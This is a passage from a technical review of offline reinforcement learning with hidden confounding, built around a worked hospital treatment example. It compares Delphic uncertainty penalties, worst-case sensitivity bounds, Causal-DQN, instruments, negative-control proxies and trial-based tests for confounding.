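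Hospitals have no obviously better way to tune λ. Rhee compared fitted Q-evaluation with the simpler practice of trusting the values a policy learned during training, and found that those values overstated improvement by a factor of 5 to 131 across about 450 training runs. Pace and colleagues say that choosing settings in offline learning remains an open problem and that experts could help decide how strong the penalty should be. They also say their method needs less expert judgement than *sensitivity analysis*, in which an analyst assumes a limit on how strong the confounding is, but that advantage shrinks if experts have to choose λ.

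### Which worlds do the fitted models cover?

Pace and colleagues report that about ten models gave nearly the same delphic uncertainty in the simulator as more than thirty, so ten are enough to estimate the variance among models of this type. But models of this type may not represent the full set of compatible worlds, and adding more of them would not reveal the gap, just as adding members to an ordinary ensemble would not reveal an error that all of them share.

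Varying the priors may also add less diversity than it seems to. Suppose one model's prior for z has a variance of 1 and another's has a variance of 0.01. Dividing z by ten and multiplying the weights that act on it by ten turns the first model into the second, with the same predictions and the same distance between encoder and prior. Both priors therefore allow the same worlds, and any difference between the fitted models comes from the training process. The models also fit the records only approximately, so poor fit may cause part of their disagreement.

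A small test in the paper's appendix shows how much depends on the fitting. A program chose each of three actions a third of the time, and the learner saw 5,000 action-reward pairs.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average recorded reward | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| True value if imposed | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Delphic estimate of the value | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Delphic uncertainty | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.28 |

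The Delphic method correctly chose action 2, while a learner that relied on the recorded averages would choose one of the others. But the records do not justify such a low uncertainty for action 2. The program took each action in only a third of cases, so nobody knows what reward that action would have earned in the other two thirds. With rewards between 0 and 1, the value of action 2 could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83, a range as wide as those for actions 1 and 3. A world in which action 2 is the confounded one would fit the same records, but the fitted models evidently did not represent such worlds.

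So the priors, network designs and training procedure limit how much hidden confounding the method considers, as an assumed Γ does in sensitivity analysis. Pace and colleagues reply that their settings can be chosen by quantitative means, with arguably less knowledge of the field. They also say that how best to approximate the set of worlds is an open question and that guarantees need further theoretical work. Needing less expertise is convenient, but it also makes the assumptions harder to criticise. Clinicians can discuss whether doctors might be four times as likely to give a drug to mild cases as to severe ones, but they have little basis for judging the prior variance of z.

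### Equal penalties in the treatment example

Even a perfect estimate of delphic uncertainty would not always correct a wrong ranking. In the treatment example, the value of each treatment differs by 0.15 between the severity and coin-toss worlds, so the variances are equal whatever probabilities we give the two worlds. The penalties cancel, and the learner still chooses A. (With the published formula, only the treatment that the policy currently favours gets a penalty, but A still wins at any λ up to 1.)

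The method succeeded with three actions because the fitted models assigned much more uncertainty to the confounded actions than to the third. It can't help when every action is equally uncertain.

A penalty on whole policies would work better here. The doctors' even split between A and B has the same value in both worlds, so it would get no penalty. A learner that considered both worlds equally likely and subtracted ten times the variance of a policy's value from its expected value would give A to about 61% of patients. This policy would cure 59% of patients in the severity world. Penalising A and B separately doesn't account for A doing well in exactly the world where B does badly.

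Pace and colleagues suggest that their penalty may also keep the policy close to what doctors do, which would limit the harm from confounding. Their results only partly support this. With no variables hidden, the Delphic policy differed from the doctors in 21.7% of decisions, compared with 23.1% for conservative Q-learning. With all 14 variables hidden, it differed in 35.2%, compared with 33.4% for conservative Q-learning. The largest differences were for very ill patients. It tended to give these patients less fluid and fewer vasopressors than the doctors did.

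The team that proposed the Delphic method ran all the experiments on it described here, so an independent replication would be valuable. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the method as an option when no extra variables are available to correct the confounding. Li and colleagues instead plan for the worst environment compatible with the records. Their method beat a standard deep Q-network on confounded Atari games, whereas planning for the worst fitted world was the least successful version in the sepsis simulator. The difference may be because Li and colleagues calculate the worst case from a formula rather than searching for it among ten fitted models.

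## Can worst-case bounds protect a policy?

A learner can also calculate the lowest value each policy could have in any world that fits the records, and choose the policy for which this minimum is highest. This worst-case bound comes from a formula, whereas the Delphic penalty depends on which rival models a program happens to fit. If the formula's assumptions hold, the policy will do at least as well as its bound. But the bound doesn't show which treatment is better, and in the treatment example the worst-case rule still picks A.

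### Bounds that assume nothing about the doctors

Li and colleagues credit the first bounds of this kind for observational data to Charles Manski, an economist. In the treatment example they are the familiar 0.35 to 0.85 for A and 0.25 to 0.75 for B, which allow for any outcome among the patients who did not get the treatment. For any reward between r_min and r_max,

$$\pi_b(a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a] + (1-\pi_b(a))\,r_{\min} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[r\mid do(a)] \;\le\; \pi_b(a)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a] + (1-\pi_b(a))\,r_{\max}.$$

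The width of the interval is the share of patients who did not get the treatment, multiplied by the range of the reward. If the reward runs from 0 to 1 and the doctors gave A to 95% of patients and B to the rest, the interval for A would be 0.05 wide and the interval for B would be 0.95 wide.

When the lowest reward is zero, the floor for a treatment is the share of all patients who got it and recovered. The floor is 35% for A and 25% for B, so the worst-case rule picks A. The rule's choice therefore depends partly on how often doctors gave each treatment. If they had given B to 60% of patients, with the same recorded recovery rates, the floors would be 28% for A and 30% for B, and the rule would pick B.

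Without further assumptions, the records can never justify replacing the doctors' choices with a single treatment for everyone. The records show directly that the doctors cure 60 patients in 100. If everyone were given A, the only certain recoveries would be those of the 35 patients who already recovered on it. The worst-case bound for a single treatment counts only the recoveries recorded on that treatment, so it cannot exceed the doctors' cure rate.

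### Limiting the doctors' hidden reasons

The bounds become narrower if we assume that the hidden factor has only a limited influence on the doctors. The *marginal sensitivity model* limits how far it can shift the odds of a treatment from the odds given the recorded state:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_b(a\mid s,z)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s,z))}{\pi_b(a\mid s)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a\mid s))} \;\le\; \Lambda.$$

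With Λ = 1 there is no hidden confounding, and with no limit on Λ the bounds become Manski's. In the treatment example, the odds of getting A are 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 for mild cases and 1 to 4 for severe ones, so Λ has to be at least 4 to allow for how the doctors choose treatments.

To get from Λ to a bound on the value, we can use importance weights. The correct weight for a patient on A is 1/π_b(A | z), which is unknown, but the model limits it to

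$$1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_b(A)}-1\right) \;\le\; \text{weight} \;\le\; 1+\Lambda\left(\frac{1}{\pi_b(A)}-1\right).$$

At Λ = 4, each weight is between 1.25 and 5. The weights must average 2 because the half of the patients who got A must represent all patients. The worst case gives every patient who recovered the lowest weight, 1.25, so the weights of those who did not recover must average 3.75. The value of A is then 0.35 × 1.25 = 0.4375. The best case gives the lowest weight to those who did not recover, so the weights of those who did must average about 2.32. The value of A is then 0.8125. The same steps give a range of 0.3125 to 0.6875 for B.

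| Λ | Value of A | Value of B | Least possible gain from switching B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 to 0.75 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.04 |
| 1.67 | 0.60 to 0.76 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.49 to 0.79 | 0.35 to 0.65 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.44 to 0.81 | 0.31 to 0.69 | −0.25 |
| No limit | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.75 | −0.40 |

At the smaller values of Λ, the patients who did not recover on A reach the highest allowed weight, which keeps A's lower bound from falling further. The two intervals first touch at Λ = 5/3. Below that, A looks better than B in every case the model allows, although A's true value is 0.55 and B's is 0.65. At Λ = 4, both intervals contain the true values.

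A's floor is higher than B's in every row, so the worst-case rule picks A whatever the value of Λ, and 55 patients in 100 recover. The guarantee at Λ = 4 holds, since it was only 44. A cautious hospital that compared that floor with the doctors' 60 would not make the change.

### Guarding against harm relative to a baseline

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) choose a baseline policy, such as the current standard of care, and look for the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to it. Keeping the baseline gives a relative loss of zero, so the smallest worst-case loss is never above zero. They prove that if the true weights lie within the assumed limits, the learned policy does no worse than the baseline, apart from a sampling error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The standard pessimistic guarantee instead requires that there be no hidden confounding.

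If the hospital's guideline is to give everyone B, then at Λ = 4 switching to A could worsen outcomes by up to 0.25, so the method keeps B. If the guideline is to give everyone A, switching to B could worsen them by up to 0.50, so the method keeps A. In the treatment example, the method keeps any fixed mix of the two treatments once Λ is above 5/3. This protects patients from a harmful change, but it leaves the choice between A and B to whoever wrote the guideline.

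A limit that is too low gives a false guarantee. With Λ = 1.5, the method would replace B with A and guarantee at least 4 more recoveries per 100 patients, when there would actually be 10 fewer.

Kallus and Zhou motivate the method with hormone replacement therapy. In the Women's Health Initiative, an observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%, but a parallel randomised trial stopped its hormone arm early because heart disease had become more common there. Kallus and Zhou built a partly simulated test from both studies' data, training policies on the observational records alone and using the trial data to measure how they performed. Policies learned without allowing for confounding did harm, while the robust method could improve on the baseline.

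Their worst-case calculation is looser than necessary. They divide by the total weight instead of requiring the weights to average 2, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter. In the treatment example, this gives A a range of 0.37 to 0.90 at Λ = 4. The upper end is impossible, because even Manski's bounds stop at 0.85. *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) proves that the tightest bounds come from weights that also satisfy a balancing condition, which involves a quantile of the outcome predicted from the recorded state. The example has no recorded state, so requiring the weights to average 2 is enough.

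Kallus and Zhou define the limit in terms of the outcome a patient would have on the treatment, instead of the hidden factor behind it. By that definition, Λ = 2.5 is enough to cover both true values in the treatment example, because severity only partly predicts recovery.

### Adding the uncertainty from a limited sample

The figures so far assume unlimited records. Jesson and colleagues combine the bounds with an ensemble of networks, so the interval also widens when data are scarce. Disagreement between the networks accounts for gaps in the records, and the sensitivity model accounts for unrecorded influences on the doctors.

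Each network in the ensemble learns the distribution of outcomes and the probability of treatment. From these it produces its own lower bound on the treatment's benefit for a given Λ. The final lower bound is the average over the networks minus two standard deviations:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\underline{D}(s;\Lambda,\theta)\big] - 2\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big(\underline{D}(s;\Lambda,\theta)\big)}.$$

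D is the difference in average outcome between treating and not treating, and the underline marks a lower bound. The upper bound adds two standard deviations in the same way. As records accumulate, the variance disappears, and Jesson and colleagues prove that their bounds converge to the limits set by the sensitivity model.

The same calculation applies to the value of A. At Λ = 4, with 100 patients on A, sampling uncertainty lowers the floor by about 0.06, from 0.44 to 0.38. With 10,000 patients, the floor is 0.43. The gap between 0.44 and the recorded rate of 0.70 is the allowance for confounding.

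The paper also measures what happens when the analyst assumes the wrong limit. In simulations with 1,000 patients, a policy gave the treatment only if the entire interval favoured it. The table shows 100 times the average squared difference between this policy's results and those of the best policy.

| Actual limit | Assumed 1.65 | Assumed 2.72 | Assumed 4.48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
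| 2.72 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 4.48 | 3.99 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

In this simulation, assuming far too little confounding produced about ten times the squared error of assuming far too much, or roughly three times the loss itself. This supports erring toward assuming too much, but only where the default is as harmless as it was here. If untreated patients quickly got worse, excessive caution would do more harm.

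The method also worked when handwritten digits replaced the single recorded variable. With the correct limit, average costs were between −1.40 and −1.38, compared with −1.41 for the best possible policy.

### Why long treatments make the floor collapse

Worst-case bounds widen quickly over a sequence of decisions because the weights multiply. Suppose doctors choose between A and B ten times, each with probability one half given the patient's record, and 70% of the patients who got A every time recovered. At Λ = 4, each decision multiplies a patient's weight by between 1.25 and 5. After ten decisions, the weight could be anywhere from about 9 to nearly 10 million, compared with 1,024 without confounding. The guaranteed recovery rate for always giving A is then 0.70 × 9.3/1,024, or about 0.6%.

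Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, bound the long-run average reward of a policy that runs indefinitely. They assume that past treatments do not influence the hidden confounder, and give two cases: a fixed trait of the patient, such as socioeconomic status, and a factor that takes a new value at each step. They warn that if the confounder could change in response to treatment, an analyst might have to be "exponentially conservative", or infinitely so when there is no final step.

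Under this assumption, they prove that their bounds are as tight as the data and the chosen Λ permit, and that estimates converge to them as confounded data accumulate. The bounds are hard to calculate because an exact version of the problem grows faster than exponentially with the number of states, so they also develop an approximate search and test it on a small grid world. If the search misses the true worst case, its lower bound will be too high.

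Li and colleagues avoid this search by applying Manski's bounds at every step. Their *causal Bellman equation* is a lower bound on the best value achievable from each state and action:

$$\begin{aligned}\underline{Q}(s,a) ={}& \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\mid s,a\right] \\ &+ (1-\pi_b(a\mid s))\left(r_{\min}+\gamma\min_{s'}\max_{a'}\underline{Q}(s',a')\right).\end{aligned}$$

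The first line covers the cases where the behaviour policy chose the action, and takes their rewards and next states from the records. The second covers the cases where it chose something else, and assumes the action would have earned the lowest possible reward and led to the worst possible state. The equation needs no Λ. With a single decision, it gives Manski's floors, 0.35 for A and 0.25 for B.

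Using the worst possible state makes the lower bound very cautious. Suppose stable patients on A earn an average reward of 0.7 every hour and remain stable, with γ = 0.99. The recorded value of always giving A is then 70. If doctors choose A half the time, and the records from other patients include a death with value zero, the lower bound is only 0.35/(1 − 0.495) = 0.69. If doctors chose A 99% of the time, it would be about 35. Over long horizons, the bound is most informative about actions that the behaviour policy almost always takes.

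### Causal-DQN and the masked Atari games

*Causal-DQN* trains a neural network on this equation. For each recorded step, it updates the value of every action. The action taken gets the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Every other action gets the lowest reward plus the discounted value of the worst next state. The program estimates that state's value by taking the lowest value among sampled states.

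In the masked version of Pong, the learners that used ordinary updates failed. Causal-DQN scored 21.0, slightly above the 20.8 of the demonstrator, the skilled program whose play it watched. It learned to follow the ball and place its shots in the corners, where the computer opponent could not return them. Li and colleagues tested twelve games in all, including these:

| Game | Demonstrator | Standard deep Q-network on the demonstrator's play | Causal-DQN |
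|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Boxing | 89.0 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219.2 | 1.2 | 131.2 |
| Gopher | 5,480.6 | 752.0 | 7,327.2 |
| Seaquest | 1,412.4 | 281.6 | 980.0 |
| Average of twelve games (random play = 0, demonstrator = 1) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.04 |

Causal-DQN beat the demonstrator in seven games despite seeing less of the screen. In Gopher, where the player protects carrots from a burrowing animal, the demonstrator tracked the animal's movements underground. The learner could not see the tunnel, so it waited near the centre and reacted when the animal surfaced, which worked better than tracking it.

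These are large gains, but the experiment was not strictly offline. The algorithm queries the demonstrator throughout a million steps of training, which at a hospital would mean having doctors treat new patients while the program learned. The paper states that the method does not intervene in the environment, but in its detailed pseudocode the algorithm also takes a random action with some probability at each step. Random actions are unconfounded and improve coverage. The standard networks that learned from the demonstrator collected data the same way, so this does not explain Causal-DQN's advantage over them. A learner with only a fixed record could not query the demonstrator or take random actions.

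It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from handling confounding. In six of the games, including Breakout and Seaquest, the mask hid only the score and remaining lives, which Li and colleagues say should not be a major factor in how to play. Hiding them should cause little confounding, but the standard network still did worse than random play in Breakout. Perhaps it overestimated actions that the demonstrator rarely took, a coverage problem that ordinary pessimistic methods address. Causal-DQN also gives such actions low values, so its gain may come from that instead. Comparing it with conservative Q-learning and imitation would help separate the two explanations, but the paper includes neither comparison.

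The theory also assumes that the hidden factor is drawn independently at each step. In masked Pong, the hidden factor is the opponent's paddle, which stays close to where it was a moment earlier, so the proof does not strictly apply. The good score is evidence that the method can work even when this assumption fails, but it does not support the guarantee.

Results were more mixed with a second, mostly stronger demonstrator. Causal-DQN's average fell to 0.55 of this demonstrator's level, although its raw scores rose in most games. It lost in Boxing, with a score of −16.9, because the demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the mask covered. When Li and colleagues masked the other half instead, Causal-DQN reached the maximum score of 100. In Asterix it scored 586, slightly below a standard network with memory and far below the demonstrator's 250,182.

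### Optimistic bounds for simulated robots

Juliani and colleagues use an upper bound instead of a lower one. Their learner can be optimistic because it can practise in the environment and find out when it is wrong. They replace the lowest reward and the worst next state in the causal Bellman equation with the highest reward and the best next state, which gives an upper bound on the value of each state. Differences in this bound then guide the learner's practice.

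If φ(s) is the bound for state s, the learner receives γφ(s′) − φ(s) in addition to each reward. Over a whole trajectory these additions cancel, apart from a term for the starting state, so they don't change which policy is best. A misleading bound can still slow the learner down or send it in the wrong direction for a while.

Experiments tested this on simulated robots in 18 settings, each with one or more sensor readings removed from both the records and the learner's view. Conservative Q-learning was an alternative source of guidance. The table shows scores relative to a learner that practised without guidance.

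| Source of help | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Values from conservative Q-learning | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Causal upper bounds | 1.29 | 1.09 |
| Memory of earlier observations, no guidance | 1.93 | 0.89 |

Guidance from conservative Q-learning lowered performance on average. When the hidden reading was the thigh angle of a one-legged hopping robot, this guidance lowered the score from 1,450 to 1,096, while the causal bounds raised it to 2,762. The values from conservative Q-learning were therefore a poor guide under confounding, but the team didn't test its policy, so we can't tell how well that policy would have done by itself.

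Much of the causal bounds' mean advantage comes from one setting, in which the hopping robot could not sense four angular velocities. Without that setting, the mean is 1.14. Memory worked far better there, scoring 3,468 against 1,442, probably because a learner can infer a velocity by comparing successive angles, but it did badly on several of the more complex robots. When all four of the hopping robot's angles were hidden, the causal bounds gave no benefit, and conservative Q-learning did best, though its score of 557 was still very low.

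The bounds are also only approximate in these experiments. With continuous actions, the probability of any exact action is zero, so the program uses a density instead. It also averages over recorded actions, although the equation calls for a maximum, and searches for the best next state only near the current one. The result may not be a true upper bound. An online learner can recover from such an error, but a hospital relying on an approximate lower bound could not.

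### Choosing a limit, and paying for it

The right Λ is 4 for the severity hospital and 1 for the coin-tossing hospital, but no one can determine this from the records. Someone has to choose Λ from knowledge of how doctors make decisions.

It can help to compare the hidden factor with recorded ones, as Kallus and Zhou recommend. An analyst omits a variable such as age, measures how much this changes the estimated probability of treatment, and asks whether anything unrecorded could plausibly matter as much. The answer depends heavily on which variable is omitted. In the intensive-care records from Bern, hiding surgical status produced a confounding strength of 3.2, and hiding age produced 48. These figures compare probabilities instead of odds, but they give an idea of the range. With a limit of 48 on the odds, the interval for A would be 0.36 to 0.85, hardly narrower than with no limit.

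Another approach is to report the smallest Λ at which the conclusion fails. Jesson and colleagues use this number to decide which recommendations to withhold, starting with those that the least confounding could overturn. In the treatment example it is 1.67, so a clinician who knows that doctors are much more likely to give A to mild cases could see that the recommendation is fragile without having to choose an exact limit. The vasopressin study calculates how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to overturn its conclusion, which serves the same purpose.

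Too much caution also leads to avoidable deaths. At Λ = 4, a hospital whose guideline is A will keep A, even though B would save ten more patients in every hundred. A different worst-case rule minimises the largest possible shortfall from the better treatment. Because the advantage of A over B could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.50, this rule assigns A to two thirds of patients and B to the rest. In the severity world, about 58% of them recover, compared with 55% if everyone gets A, 60% under the doctors' choices and 65% if everyone gets B.

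## Which data or assumptions would remove the error?

Penalties and worst-case bounds can limit the harm from confounding error, but they don't correct the estimate. Correcting it requires either data in which something other than the doctors' judgement determined the treatment, or an assumption that relates the hidden severity to something on the chart. More records of the same kind can't correct it, which is why Young classifies uncertainty by the kind of new data that would reduce it.

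### A small randomised trial

Suppose the hospital assigns n patients to A and n to B by lot. The recovery rate on A minus the rate on B should then be about −0.10 in the severity world and 0.20 in the coin-toss world. Chance gives this difference a standard deviation of √((0.2475 + 0.2275)/n) = 0.689/√n in the severity world and 0.678/√n in the coin-toss world. To misidentify each world only 5% of the time, the hospital needs a cut-off 1.645 standard deviations from both expected values:

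$$\frac{1.645\,(0.689+0.678)}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.30, \qquad n \approx 56.2.$$

57 patients on each treatment are enough if the cut-off is a difference of about 0.05. With the existing records, the two error rates add up to 100% under any rule, no matter how many records there are.

The trial can be this small only because the hospital has already narrowed the possibilities to two known ones. Otherwise, it would need about 373 patients on each treatment for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result in B's favour.

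The records can also make a trial smaller. They already show how patients whom doctors choose for A do on A, but not how patients chosen for B would do on A, which is 40% in one world and 70% in the other. If the doctors first stated their choice, it would be enough for the hospital to then give A to about 28 patients selected at random from those chosen for B. But doctors who think they know which drug suits a patient may refuse to let it be assigned at random.

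### Recording what the doctors saw

If the chart included severity, a learner could compare treatments within each group and then average over all patients:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid do(a)] = \sum_z P(z)\,\mathbb{E}[r\mid a,z].$$

This gives the true values, 0.55 for A and 0.65 for B. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2025) lists three conditions for this kind of adjustment. *Consistency* means the treatment is clearly defined and one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. *Positivity* means every kind of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. *Unconfoundedness* means there is no hidden confounder.

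If the doctors never gave A to severe cases, positivity would fail. Recording severity would then show only that the value of A lies between 0.40 and 0.90.

More often, the chart records severity imperfectly. If a note on each chart classifies the patient correctly 80% of the time, adjusting for the note gives 0.66 for A and 0.54 for B, so most of the error remains and A still looks better. The ranking would change only if the note were correct at least about 94% of the time. Recording many variables therefore doesn't guarantee that the error is removed if the ones that matter are noisy.

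### Something that moves the treatment and nothing else

An instrument can help even when severity is missing from the data. For example, A might sometimes run short for reasons unrelated to the patients, and doctors might then give it to half as many mild cases and half as many severe ones.

| | Ordinary days | Shortage days |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get A | 50% | 25% |
| All patients who recover, severity world | 60% | 62.5% |
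| All patients who recover, coin-toss world | 60% | 55% |

The comparison is between all the patients on one kind of day and all those on the other, so it doesn't matter which patients the doctors picked for A. Dividing the difference in recovery by the difference in treatment gives the effect of A relative to B:

$$\frac{0.600-0.625}{0.50-0.25} = -0.10.$$

In the coin-toss world the same calculation gives 0.20, so the dates of the shortages separate two hospitals that otherwise have identical records.

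The key condition is that the shortage affects recovery only through the choice of treatment. If shortage days were also understaffed, and the understaffing alone cut recovery by five percentage points, the calculation would give +0.10, which favours A.

The simple ratio also assumes that the hidden factor doesn't change how much better one treatment is than the other. This assumption fails in the earlier variant, where A cures 90% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones, while B cures 60% and 50%. Both treatments cure 55% of patients overall, but the ratio would put A ahead by 0.18, because the shortage mostly changes the treatment of mild cases.

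Weak instruments require many records. Telling the two worlds apart with 5% error each way would take about 925 patients on each kind of day, or about 144,000 if the shortage lowered the use of A by only two percentage points.

### Two imperfect signs of severity

One noisy note is not enough for adjustment, but two can be. Let a nurse's rating w and a laboratory result each classify patients correctly 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to each other. Among the patients whom the doctors gave A, the records would show this:

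| Laboratory result | Nurse's rating is "mild" | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 76.5% | 77.1% |
| Severe | 50% | 55% |

A *bridge function* b assigns a score to each nurse's rating so that the average score equals the recovery rate in both rows:

$$0.765\,b(\text{mild})+0.235\,b(\text{severe})=0.771,$$

$$0.5\,b(\text{mild})+0.5\,b(\text{severe})=0.55.$$

The solution is a score of 0.967 for a rating of "mild" and 0.133 for "severe". Each rating applies to half of the hospital's patients, so the average score over all patients is 0.55, the true value of A. The same steps give 0.65 for B.

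This works even though the learner has no data on which patients were severe, because the two rows contain different mixtures of mild and severe cases. Scores that match the recovery rate in both mixtures must also match it within each group. The scores average 0.8 × 0.967 + 0.2 × 0.133 = 0.80 for mild cases and 0.30 for severe cases, which are their recovery rates on A.

The nurse's rating is a *negative control outcome* here because it is independent of the treatment once severity is fixed. The laboratory result is a *negative control action* because it is independent of recovery and the nurse's rating once severity and treatment are fixed. Both must also carry enough information about severity. For example, a rating with two values can't distinguish three grades of severity.

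If the nurse copied the laboratory result, the bridge equations would give 0.66 for A, the same as if there were only one sign. The two signs would always agree, but they would also always agree if both were perfectly accurate, and in that case 0.66 would be correct. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the ward produces its ratings.

### Pessimism after the correction

Once a value is identifiable, the fixed error b in the earlier bound on a pessimistic learner's loss is zero, and only the sampling penalty U remains. With 1,000 randomly assigned patients on each treatment, U is 0.047, and subtracting it lowers the estimated values to about 0.50 for A and 0.60 for B. The learner picks B and loses nothing, which is within the guaranteed limit of 0.094. With 1,000 patients on each treatment whose doctors chose the treatment, the learner picked A and its loss exceeded that limit.

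Lu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders*, prove a guarantee of this kind for sequences of decisions. In their setting, the doctors see the patient's true state at each step, but the chart holds only an imperfect observation o of it. For a policy that looks only at the current observation, the previous observation can serve as the negative control action z, and the current one as the negative control outcome w. The hospital therefore needs no extra measurements beyond one taken before treatment starts. The bridge functions satisfy an equation much like the Bellman equation, solved backwards from the last step:

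$$\mathbb{E}\big[b_h(a_h,w_h)\mid a_h,z_h\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\pi(a_h\mid o_h)\Big(r_h+\gamma\sum_{a'}b_{h+1}(a',w_{h+1})\Big)\,\Big|\,a_h,z_h\Big].$$

Every variable in it is recorded in the patients' charts. The value of policy π is b₁(a, w₁) summed over the possible first actions a and averaged over the recorded patients.

A finite sample leaves some doubt about the bridge functions, so the algorithm chooses a policy pessimistically. For each policy, it keeps every set of bridge functions that fits the equations almost as well as the best fit, and scores the policy by the lowest value any of them gives. It then chooses the policy with the highest score. With high probability the true bridge functions are among those kept, so a policy's score exceeds its true value by no more than sampling error.

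With n trajectories of H steps, the loss compared with the best policy is then at most of order

$$H\sqrt{\frac{C^{*}\log N}{n}},$$

where N measures how complicated the candidate functions are and C* measures how well the records cover the best policy. The bound needs function classes rich enough to contain the true bridge functions. It does not need good coverage of other policies. Four times as many trajectories halve it, just as in the theory without confounding.

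C* also depends on how informative the negative controls are. In the treatment example, if the laboratory result were right 60% of the time instead of 80%, the same guarantee would require about seven times as many records. The method's uncertainty therefore accounts for a weak proxy. But if a proxy is invalid, such as a rating copied from the laboratory, the equations can still have a precise but wrong solution, so the uncertainty doesn't reflect the problem.

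These conditions are hard to meet on a ward. Lu and colleagues assume that the doctors' choices depend only on the hidden state, so measurement errors on the chart must not influence treatment. But doctors read the same monitors that supply the chart's readings, and a falsely low blood pressure may well lead them to give a drug. Counting the reading as part of the hidden state doesn't help, because the state would then have more possible values than the reading that is supposed to reveal it. Policies that use the whole history face another difficulty, because their negative control action is a single observation made before the first decision, and it has to stay informative about the patient's state at every later step. The paper is theoretical, so it offers no evidence on how often real records come close to meeting these conditions.

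Lu and colleagues also sum over a finite list of actions, while many medical decisions involve choosing a dose from a continuous range. *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2025) handles continuous actions in processes with no fixed end, but it also relies on completeness conditions, along with proxies for the reward. It aims to find a good policy, whereas most methods for confounded data only evaluate a given one. The paper also applies its method to the German Family Panel, a long-running survey, but the policy's value there is an estimate that depends on the proxies being valid.

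### Combining hospitals that each lack something

Liao and colleagues consider a policy for a new hospital when no single existing hospital resembles it closely enough. Say recovery depends on the treatment and on kidney function w, which the treatment doesn't affect. At hospital 1, patients with a given kidney function respond to treatment as they would at the new hospital, but the mix of kidney function is different. Hospital 2 has the right mix but different responses. For patients in state s, the value of treatment a at the new hospital is then

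$$\mathbb{E}^{(2)}\big[h_1(w,a,s)\mid s\big],$$

the response h₁ learned at hospital 1, averaged over the kidney function found at hospital 2. The doctors' choices at hospital 1 are confounded, so the method uses instruments to estimate h₁.

The team tested this in a simulation where a hidden factor influenced the treatment, the outcome and the variable w. They compared the full method with versions that each left something out. They measured error as the root-mean-square difference between the estimated and true values of the treatments.

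| Version | Error with plenty of data |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.085, still falling at 16,000 records per source |
| Hospital 1 only | levels off near 0.24 |
| Both hospitals, no instruments | levels off near 0.30 |
| All records pooled, no correction | levels off near 0.31 |
| Hospital 2 only | levels off near 0.37 |

With 250 records per source, the full method's error was about 1.7, far above where the other methods' errors leveled off. Removing a bias can greatly reduce precision, so a hospital with few records may not lower its overall error.

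Results were similar for sequences of five decisions. The full method's shortfall from the best policy fell from 0.119 with 1,000 trajectories per source to 0.005 with 32,000. Pooling the records left a shortfall of about 0.44, and omitting the instruments left about 0.055. The shortfalls of these simpler methods grew with the number of decisions, while the full method's stayed flat.

The simulated data satisfied the method's assumptions by design, so these results show that the correction works when the assumptions are true. Performance worsened gradually when the team gave the reward a component that the model couldn't represent, and weaker instruments also made it worse. Pessimism played little part in the main comparisons, so they are better evidence for the correction alone than for the correction combined with pessimism.

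### Checks that can reveal confounding

A hospital with no usable instrument or proxies can still look for signs that its records are confounded. The check needs another dataset, variable or assumption, because the severity and coin-tossing hospitals have the same treatments and outcomes on record. An uncertainty estimate computed from the original records adds none of these, so it can't detect the confounding.

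One option is to compare the observational records with a trial too small to settle the question by itself. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) consider newly approved drugs, for which a trial already exists and regulators then collect observational data. Their test computes the range of effects that the observational data allow under a given sensitivity bound Λ. If the trial's estimate lies outside that range by more than sampling error, the confounding must be stronger than Λ. The smallest Λ that the test does not reject is a lower limit on the confounding strength.

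Suppose the trial with 57 patients on each treatment finds a difference of exactly −0.10. Its 95% interval runs from −0.28 to 0.08, which excludes the difference of 0.20 in the records, so the trial reveals confounding. But it shows only that Λ is at least about 1.4. Even an enormous trial would raise this lower bound only to 2.1, although the doctors' actual behaviour requires a Λ of 4, because strong confounding can shift the average effect by less than the maximum its strength allows.

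The comparison also requires that patients with the same recorded characteristics benefit equally in the trial and in ordinary care, and that the observational data include the kinds of patients who joined the trial. If trial patients got closer nursing that made one drug work better, the test could indicate confounding where there was none. Agreement between the trial and the observational data is weak reassurance, because a small trial misses moderate errors. De Bartolomeis and colleagues criticise tests that ask only whether any confounding exists, since with enough data such tests reject a study for a negligible amount of confounding.

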